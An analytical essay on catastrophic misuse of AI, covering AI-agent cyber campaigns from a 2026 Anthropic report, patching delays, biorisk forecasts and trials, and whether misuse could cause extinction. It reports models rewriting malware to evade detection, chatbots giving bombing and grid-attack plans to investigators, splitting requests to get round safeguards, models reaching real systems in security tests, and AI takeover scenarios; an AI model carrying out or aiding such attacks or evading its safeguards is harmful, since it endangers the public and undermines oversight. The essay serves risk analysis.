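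Anthropic's September 2026 report describes very different kinds of attackers working in much the same way. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs from makers of military drone parts. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if one did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. Defenders used to gain some time when they learned to detect a tool, because the attackers had to build another. Anthropic argues that this advantage is shrinking.

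A group in Hunan, China, that included two undergraduates used Claude around the clock to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One line of work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, known for data theft and extortion, stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A French-speaking activist working alone used AI access stolen from paying customers to take about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

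According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the main lesson is that skill no longer separates state hackers from lone criminals. The report's cases suggest this, but Anthropic chose them for being notable and calls them atypical. An earlier Anthropic analysis reached a similar conclusion from a broader sample of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse. The most dangerous users stood out more for how well they organised AI agents than for their technical skill.

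None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, but at least one criminal tried to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. This Russian-speaking extortionist, who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He failed to reach the model, but he stole other companies' AI access and used it for further attacks.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), an article on the news site The Record, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, across several sectors. The attackers combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". So far, then, AI has mostly made cyberattacks faster and more numerous.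 In biology, the worry is that AI will let people do something they could not do before, which is much harder to show.

### Damage so far

The documented damage is mainly stolen data and extortion. ShinyHunters' affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems holding the details of tens of millions of passengers. The hotel thief wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one victim. These serious crimes belong with present harms, and even the largest did far less damage than NotPetya.

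No public case seems to show attackers using AI to cut off electricity or water, or to shut down a hospital. The closest case in Anthropic's report is an intrusion at an energy company, where the criminals claimed they could control the current in customers' home electric car chargers. Switching many chargers on and off together could in theory strain a local grid, but Anthropic does not report that anyone tried it. The headline of the NCSC's November announcement, *Cyber chief* (2026), predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

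Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, came closest to testing what happens when very common software suddenly becomes unsafe. Security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. According to The Next Web and TechTarget, word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to build exploits before websites could install the fixes. Some organizations, including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. On 26 October SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, which were left vulnerable on purpose, but no mass exploitation.

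This is mildly encouraging, because defenders found the flaws first and the worst fears hadn't come true after five days. But attacks can come much later. WannaCry struck about two months after Microsoft published the fix for the flaw it used, and NotPetya struck more than three months after. Website owners who put off the PHP update could still be exposed long after news coverage ends.

The gap between capability and damage has several possible causes. Victims may not know or disclose that an attacker used AI. The strongest models are new, and their makers restrict dangerous uses. Motive probably matters too. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change what they want. Most of them want secrets or money, which gives them reason to avoid crippling a target, because a spy who cuts a ministry's power loses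 a source of information and an extortionist needs a victim who can still pay.

Breaking into a network is also only part of an attack on infrastructure. To black out a city, an attacker must understand the particular equipment, take control of enough of it at once and stop engineers from running it by hand. AI might help with the first two, and Cooling Tower suggests that models are beginning to handle industrial systems. It would help much less with the third, because technicians could still travel to substations and operate them manually, unless the attack had damaged equipment that takes months to replace.

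### Who gains first

Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and in some respects it helps defenders more. A software company can search its own code before release, and each fix protects every customer who installs it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed in a report that Epoch AI reviewed that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, or trial break-ins, in under three weeks. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

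At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Both observations can be true, since attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. Horne still expected incidents to increase, because AI lets attackers find old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years.

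A software fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into a working exploit, and a hospital needed 20 days to test and install the fix. The hospital was then protected ten days before the exploit was ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the hospital still needs 20, it is exposed for 18 days, however quickly the software company wrote the fix. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

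Delays in fixing software flaws are a particular problem for infrastructure. An office can install a fix and restart its computers overnight, but a water company may have to wait for planned maintenance, and some of its equipment may be so old that the manufacturer no longer writes fixes. Such organisations could use AI to find their weak points but still be unable to fix them for months.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warns that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders, and he expects automated defences to struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network risks cutting off an intensive care ward, so it will want a person to approve each change. Defenders have good reason to be cautious about giving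 agents wide powers, because over the summer models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face.

Giving defenders the best models first is the main way to make up for this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this approach differential access, and Project Glasswing is the largest example. The value of early access depends on how long the head start lasts. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and later tests found a narrower gap. Those tests came before the jump in capability to Mythos Preview, so open models may take longer to match it, but a water company should not count on having more than about a year.

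Defenders may gain more from AI in the long run, once they have fixed old software flaws and AI checks most new code before release. In the next year or two, attackers are more likely to have the advantage wherever patching is slow, which includes much of the infrastructure whose failure could kill people.

### Cyberattacks compared with epidemics

Cyberattacks illustrate a near and fairly well understood danger better than epidemics do. Attackers use AI models against real victims, so sceptics who want to see harm before taking a risk seriously can already find some. A public institute can also repeat its tests whenever a new model appears.

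The case that cyberattacks could be catastrophic is weaker than the case for engineered epidemics. Natural epidemics have killed millions of people, so there is little doubt that an engineered one could. No cyberattack is known to have killed even fifty people, and even NotPetya fell far short of OpenAI's financial threshold. The evidence that AI could make cyberattacks far more destructive comes from tests without defenders and from crimes much smaller than NotPetya.

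Because the evidence accumulates gradually, a defender of the two-way division could call cyberattacks a present harm that is getting worse, and it would be hard to say when they stopped being one. That would preserve the sorting claim but not the bundling claim that near harms are limited, since the category could then extend from stolen passwords to a long national blackout without any new kind of AI.

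A series of small attacks can also mislead, because a few attacks account for a large share of the losses. Thousands of ordinary ransomware cases up to the spring of 2017 gave little reason to expect that one attack would cost $10 billion, as NotPetya did soon afterward. A run of AI-assisted thefts without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence about how bad the worst attack will be. Smaller attacks do give warning, which a first engineered epidemic might not, but the warning only helps if people act on it. NotPetya used the same Microsoft flaw as WannaCry, which had closed hospital departments across England six weeks earlier, and many computers still lacked the fix.

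## How likely a misuse catastrophe is

An AI system that can help make a virus or break into a network leads to catastrophe only if somebody wants to cause one, persists long enough and avoids detection. Most public evidence is about the AI systems, because they are easy to test. Showing that catastrophic misuse is less speculative than extinction also requires evidence about the attackers, which is much scarcer.

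### The factors behind an estimate

The usual method is to split the probability into factors and multiply them. Suppose 1,000 people would like to start an epidemic, one in 100 of them makes a serious attempt in a given year, and one attempt in 10,000 would succeed without AI. The chance of an epidemic is then about 0.1% a year. If AI makes success five times as likely, the chance rises to 0.5%, and safeguards that remove half of the increase bring it down to 0.3%. These numbers are invented, but in any estimate made this way, an error in one factor causes an error in the result.

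In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) uses evidence to estimate the likelihood of one kind of attack, in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti begins with the people who have the education and money to try, because there are statistics on degrees but not on who wants to kill.

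| Factor | Estimate without further help from AI | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough education and money | 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science degrees, 200 million others | High: official statistics |
| Share who could make a virus in a working laboratory | About 20%, 1% and 0.1% | Low: experts disagree |
| Share of those who could also get past practical obstacles and the police | About two-thirds of the biologists and a quarter of the rest | Medium: records of other crimes |
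| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | Low: very few known cases |
| Chance that a release grows into an epidemic | 20% | Low: no public estimates |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | About 2.5 million | High: natural pandemics |

On these figures, about 89,000 people could make a virus without being caught, and someone in that group would release one roughly once a century. One release in five would cause an epidemic, which gives about a 0.15% chance of an epidemic each year. Righetti's 90% range for that yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4%.

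Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a flu virus and helps them plan an attack. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack. The assumed effect of AI is stronger than any laboratory trial has demonstrated.

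The share who would try is the hardest factor to estimate. Righetti used comparable events to estimate a rate between that of known biological plots, with perhaps two relevant cases in 30 years, and that of publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents. The public record is incomplete. It contains about eight American cases involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may have better information, but they don't publish it.

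*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly divides the harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people try, how often they succeed and how bad the result is. It uses graded phrases such as "realistic possibility" instead of percentages. Its conclusions, too, are firmer about how often attempts succeed than about how many there are or how bad the results would be.

### The record of attempts

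Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its anthrax attack in 1993 killed nobody. After its biological projects failed, it turned to the nerve gas sarin, and in 1995 its members released some on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and sending thousands to hospital. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but according to CTC Sentinel (2026), they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush's war cabinet after the September 11 attacks.

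A database that Righetti consulted lists 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 263 of them successful. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases. These rates are probably too high because failed plots often go unrecorded. Obtaining a weapon is also far from sufficient to kill thousands of people with it. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

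Another reason, besides difficulty, is that most terrorists have little use for an epidemic, which would kill their own supporters along with everyone else. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable tools that they can easily adapt. The September 11 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people with knives and ordinary airliners. But the same attack showed the danger of relying on precedent, and a loner or a doomsday sect may care less than al-Qaeda about who dies.

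There is better evidence that violent groups want AI than that they want to cause epidemics. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports being told by former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram that they had begun using AI years ago. Juelich also describes a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, got viable plans for bombings and attacks on the electrical grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. Even if bombings became more frequent or deadlier, few would kill thousands of people.

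Many people attempt cyberattacks, but nobody knows how often an intruder would want to cause mass harm, or whether the damage could reach that scale before engineers restored the systems.

### What forecasters expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey on the biological risk, reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Respondents first gave an unconditional estimate, then estimated the chance assuming that language models had reached various capabilities.

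In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert first put the risk at 0.3%, then at 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. Their median estimate of the risk there was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two sets of safeguards. The first would require companies to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, and the second would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase in risk. But the forecasters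 assumed the safeguards would work and apply everywhere, which the spread of open-weight models makes unlikely.

Later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the institute surveyed another 77 people, and their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. A model passing the test therefore doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. The respondents may not have known about the result, or they may have thought that a model able to answer virologists' questions was less dangerous than the first panel had imagined.

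These 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their predictions with what happened:

| | Completed the core tasks with the internet alone | Completed them with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
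| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

When 65 of them answered again, knowing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. So they considered such trials relevant, but expected a fivefold increase in novices' success rate to raise the risk by much less than a factor of five.

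None of these percentages is purely a forecast of misuse. "Human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, and the institute's figures don't separate these from deliberate attacks. Righetti's 0.15% covers only deliberate attacks, but it excludes those by states and large groups, and it includes epidemics a tenth as deadly. Late in 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030, or a little under 2% a year. That question also counted epidemics among animals and crops.

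### Ten years and the worst cases

Small yearly risks add up over a decade. If the chance of an epidemic is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. A yearly risk of 0.3% gives about 3% over ten years, and 1.5% gives about 14%. The later median of 0.2% gives 2%. The forecasters were asked only about 2028, and the formula assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years, which is unlikely while AI systems and safeguards are changing.

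Expected harm also depends on how bad the worst epidemics are. Suppose nine in ten human-caused epidemics kill 200,000 people each, and the tenth kills many more. The tenth raises the average death toll, which is multiplied by the yearly probability of an epidemic to give expected deaths per year. This is a long-run average, and in nearly every year nobody would die.

| Deaths in the worst one in ten | Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | Expected deaths a year at 1.5% |
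|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 380,000 | 1,140 | 5,700 |
| 20 million | 2.18 million | 6,540 | 32,700 |
| 200 million | 20.18 million | 60,540 | 302,700 |

Raising the probability from 0.3% to 1.5% multiplies expected deaths by five. Making the deadliest tenth of epidemics ten times deadlier, while leaving the rest unchanged, multiplies expected deaths by about six or nine.

Rare, very large epidemics also account for much of the average death toll in data on natural pandemics. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000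 to 52,000.

Even the headline figures depend on how one treats these extremes. Righetti gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without further AI help, yet 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The figures probably differ because 2,000 is the median of many simulated outcomes, and a few enormous death tolls barely affect a median. The mean is probably a better guide to how much to spend on prevention, and it would make the problem look bigger.

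### The Belfer Center's predictions

In October 2026 the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by four researchers including Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a failure has already happened and try to work out what led to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack made with AI may occur. It uses the same threshold for "major" as California's law.

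In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the kind of attack is one of two things he thinks people can foresee. He expects a biological, chemical or cyber attack, the areas that AI companies and government institutes worry about most. An AI-planned bombing that killed 60 people would count against this as a forecast about terrorism in general, but it would not test predictions about only those three kinds of attack. With a threshold as low as 50 casualties, and chatbots that will plan bombings when federal investigators ask, a bombing could easily come before any of the three.

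Casper also expects that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Investigators would refute this if they found that the attacker had used a well-protected closed model, perhaps by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests. But after an attack, any closed model that had helped would look poorly protected, so the prediction can be tested only if someone defines good protection beforehand, for example by how many hours a skilled tester needs to get round it. Confirming the prediction could also be difficult, because an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer may leave no record.

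Predictions like these would be useful after a first attack, when governments will be under pressure to act quickly and may blame the wrong thing. But we can't learn from them how likely an attack is. They will remain untested if no attack ever happens. Even if one happens exactly as Casper expects, the 0.3% estimate could still have been far too high or too low.

### The case against forecasting the unprecedented

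Experts have little record of success at predicting events that have never happened. A 2005 survey organised by Senator Richard Lugar gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as an attack. A single year's outcome also can't show whether a forecast of 0.3% was accurate, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if the true chance were 0.003% or 3%.

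Critics can also cite the recent surveys, in which forecasters expected models to acquire the relevant knowledge years later than they did, and then greatly overestimated how much that knowledge would help novices. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, predicted the trial's results least accurately, although there were only 17 of them. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, adds that a wrong forecast can do harm, arguing that warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s distracted the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism.

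One reply is that people who refuse to estimate a risk still act as if it had some size. Daniel Carpenter notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants the same exercise for severe AI risks (Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). The example gives only limited support for such estimates, because an insurer has to set some price even if it is wrong, and after September 11 many insurers stopped covering terrorism until Congress agreed to share the losses.

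An estimate of catastrophic misuse based on the historical record is still a forecast, and sometimes a bad one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It suggests that analysts first work out catastrophic scenarios in detail, then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. A vivid scenario can make an event seem likelier than it is, so the people making the estimates need to be willing to judge a compelling scenario improbable.

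Researchers can score forecasts about parts of the risk even if they can't score forecasts of the whole. The laboratory trial let them do this, showing that superforecasters' predictions deserved more trust than virologists', and it lowered the overall estimate. The forecasters' answers also converged afterwards, but they had seen one another's predictions by then, so some of the agreement may have been conformity. The objection is therefore right that the estimates are too imprecise to rank policies by the difference between 0.2% and 0.3%. The surveys are more useful for showing which findings would change informed people's minds, and by roughly how much.

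### What "speculative" can mean

Catastrophic misuse of AI is speculative in that it has never happened and estimates of its likelihood are still largely guesswork. How it would happen is much less speculative, because there is some evidence about it.

| | Documented harms | Catastrophic misuse | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence | Victims, court cases, audits | None | None |
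| Indirect evidence | Similar harms from older software | Natural epidemics, past plots, real intrusions, trials with people | Misbehaviour by current models, arguments about later ones |
| Main unknowns | Cases that nobody reports | How many people would try, how much AI helps skilled ones, how bad the worst case is | Whether AI far beyond human ability will exist, what it would do, whether people could stop it |
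| What "speculative" can fairly mean | That the total is uncertain | That the estimate joins tested parts to guesses | That the case rests mostly on systems nobody has built |

Published work on extinction from AI is mainly about conditions and mechanisms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), for example, examines the conditions under which AI could contribute to extinction and why safeguards or recovery might fail. Such analysis can show that a scenario is coherent, but not how likely it is. Some analysts interviewed by ABC News for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) expected calamity without adequate safeguards, while others called the idea vague and far-fetched.

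Estimates of extinction risk vary enormously depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of a book predicting that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Because these people had chosen to attend, their estimates are weak evidence of informed opinion in general.

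A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a fairer comparison, because the same people estimated the risk of disasters of different sizes from engineered pathogens. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters gave a median 0.8% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and biological risk experts gave 3%, less than four times as high. For extinction, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold difference.

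However, experts can disagree just as widely about smaller catastrophes. In the first survey of the 77 forecasters, a quarter put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. Anyone who dismisses estimates of extinction risk because experts disagree would have to dismiss these as well. The middle category has the advantage that an eight-week experiment could narrow the range, and a better experiment could narrow it further.

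A risk can be worth planning for even when its probability is this uncertain. Dutch engineers designed the main sea defences of Holland for a flood expected once in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year, although their records covered only a small fraction of that time. The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic is at least twenty times higher. The engineers could measure storms, but a government planning for an engineered epidemic has less evidence, so it has good reason to pay for more experiments as well as defences.

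## Whether a misuse catastrophe could lead to extinction

A government has good reason to prepare for an attack that starts an epidemic and kills ten million people, even if humanity is certain to recover. People whose main concern is extinction may ask whether such an attack could lead to something worse. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published after researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might wipe out humanity, describes two broad paths to that outcome, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The article adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

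Catastrophic misuse, by definition, leaves humanity alive. It could contribute to extinction only if an attack were far more destructive than that, or if the damage led to later disasters. Otherwise, it falls between present harms and existential risk only in scale. It would link the two causally only if it made an existential catastrophe more likely.

### Parfit's comparison

How much the causal link matters depends on how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*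 sets out the comparison, which depends on what the surviving 1% could do. If they rebuilt civilisation, human history could continue for many millions of years, which extinction would prevent.

Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. This looks right only if the count includes people who would otherwise be born. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion people, and killing the survivors would add only 83 million deaths. But *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes an estimate by Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that about a quadrillion people will have lived if humanity lasts another ten million years, which is typical for a successful species. Losing nearly all of them would be about 120,000 times as large a loss as the 8.2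 billion deaths.

Most people seem to disagree with Parfit. The Psychologist describes a survey of 1,251 members of the British public that used versions of his comparison. One group compared no catastrophe with catastrophes that killed 80% and 100% of humanity. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%, even though the last step in this version kills about 1.7 billion people, far more than in Parfit's own example.

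People who share Parfit's view have reason to care about misuse, mainly because it might lead to extinction. Suppose an epidemic kills ten million people and has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction. On Sagan and Turco's total, that chance accounts for as many expected lost lives as the epidemic itself. If the chance is any higher, the immediate deaths are the smaller part of the expected harm.

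Other dangers could still deserve more attention from people trying to prevent extinction. Suppose a funder thinks that a misuse catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century, that one in 10,000 such catastrophes would lead to extinction, and that loss of control of AI has a 1% chance of ending humanity. By these estimates, loss of control is 1,000 times more likely than misuse to cause extinction, so the funder would work on it first unless misuse were vastly easier to prevent.

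Some philosophers reject Parfit's view because they think never being born harms nobody. They still have reason to care about extinction, because it would kill everyone alive. For them, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would add 830,000 expected deaths to the ten million from an epidemic. Those additional deaths matter, but they hardly change the case for preventing the epidemic.

### Killing everyone directly

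Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet, leaving aside whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

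They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but that is too few to irradiate all usable farmland, and people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Burning cities would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. They expected a full nuclear war to be cataclysmic but to leave some people alive.

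Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the survivors would be scattered, with about 100 in a city of a million people, and they would need to find food and one another. Someone could probably also design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everybody it reached, though the attacker would then have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't establish that this was a likely extinction risk, and couldn't rule it out.

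Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide alone would not do. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat" while finding it unclear what AI would contribute. Releasing that much gas secretly would be difficult. In 2018 scientists noticed unreported emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed. An attacker could avoid such monitoring by storing the gas and releasing it all at once, but would then have to hide an enormous stockpile.

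Vermeer's team concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and get people to help, and the ability to continue after society collapsed. A person misusing AI would find some of these easier than an AI acting alone, because he could rent a building and handle equipment himself. Continuing after a collapse would be harder, because an epidemic he started might kill him or cut off the electricity his AI system needed before he reached the last isolated communities.

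The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It saw no reason why a superintelligence should limit itself to the three methods the researchers had thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that took control in this way could exterminate people later, by any means and at any speed.

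The Rotterdam figure leaves out the German army, which had already overrun much of the country, so it understates the force behind the surrender. The general criticism is fair, but it strengthens the case for worrying about loss of control more than about misuse. People who conquered the world with AI would usually want living subjects. Their rule could still be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever remove them.

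### Collapse and recovery

A less lethal attack might destroy civilisation and leave survivors who later die out or never rebuild it. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, a much smaller population "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". The added danger depends on how long recovery takes and how often further catastrophes occur. If recovery takes 1,000 years and each century brings a 1% chance of a disaster that kills the remaining people, they have about a 10% chance of dying out before they recover. If the chance is 5% a century, that rises to about 40%.

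Humanity's past suggests that the natural risk of extinction is well below 1% per century. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and for most of that time there were at most a few million people, with no writing and little medicine. If natural disasters had posed a 1% risk of extinction each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in a trillion. This record may be somewhat misleading, because only a species that survived could examine it. Survivors of a modern collapse would also face dangers that early humans did not, such as engineered viruses and leftover nuclear weapons, and few would know how to hunt, or to farm without fuel.

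Survivors might not rebuild an industrial civilisation, but they wouldn't start from nothing. If one per cent of humanity survived, that would be 83 million people, about the population of Germany. They would inherit books, refined metal, and crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors with these resources could probably do it again. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population without ending its civilisation.

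The main reason to doubt recovery is that industrialisation began only once, with the help of coal that miners could reach easily, and much of that coal is gone. Survivors might rebuild farming towns but fail to industrialise for lack of cheap energy, or they might industrialise more slowly with charcoal and water power. Parfit's comparison assumes something like recovery. If a war that killed 99% of people left the rest as subsistence farmers forever, it would be an existential catastrophe, and killing the survivors would add much less to the loss.

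The chance of recovery also depends on the kind of attack. An epidemic leaves buildings, machines and libraries standing but kills people who know how to run them. A cyberattack should be much easier to recover from, because most of the people who can repair the stopped machines are still alive. Nuclear war kills people and destroys buildings and machines. According to a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute (2022), civilisation withstood the use of a small number of nuclear weapons in the Second World War, but a larger number would test it.

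Nobody knows how much damage would cause civilisation to collapse, but it must be well above the minimum that counts as catastrophic misuse. Covid-19 killed millions of people without bringing civilisation close to collapse. An engineered epidemic would probably have to kill hundreds of millions before recovery was seriously in doubt.

### Existential risk factors

A smaller attack might still raise the chance of extinction by making some other disaster more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that has this effect without being an existential catastrophe itself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give the usual example of a war between great powers. Humanity might survive the war itself, but it could push governments to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

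A 2022 paper describes several paths to existential risk from AI that already exists or is close to deployment, without assuming AGI. An AI arms race could take money and attention away from work on other dangers, and developers who got used to neglecting safety might do the same when building AGI. Better cyber-espionage might tempt a nuclear power to strike first. Algorithms that spread false claims about vaccines could weaken the response to a deadly pandemic, and AI surveillance could help a dictatorship become permanent. More directly, someone might misuse AI to help engineer a pathogen. At the time, the treaty banning biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

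These paths are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of them raises the risk. A frightening event can also lower the risk. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to nuclear war, and within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. A misuse catastrophe might similarly lead governments to take precautions that prevent a larger one.

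*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes how governments might instead react badly to an attack. After an attack with an engineered virus, they might restrict biological research so tightly that scientists could not respond to a worse natural pandemic. They might focus on terrorism and neglect other threats, or even remove the safeguards from a superintelligence so that it could hunt down the attackers. None of this requires a sophisticated attack, but it requires an unlucky combination of events. For example, restricting research leads to extinction only if a pandemic capable of causing it then arrives.

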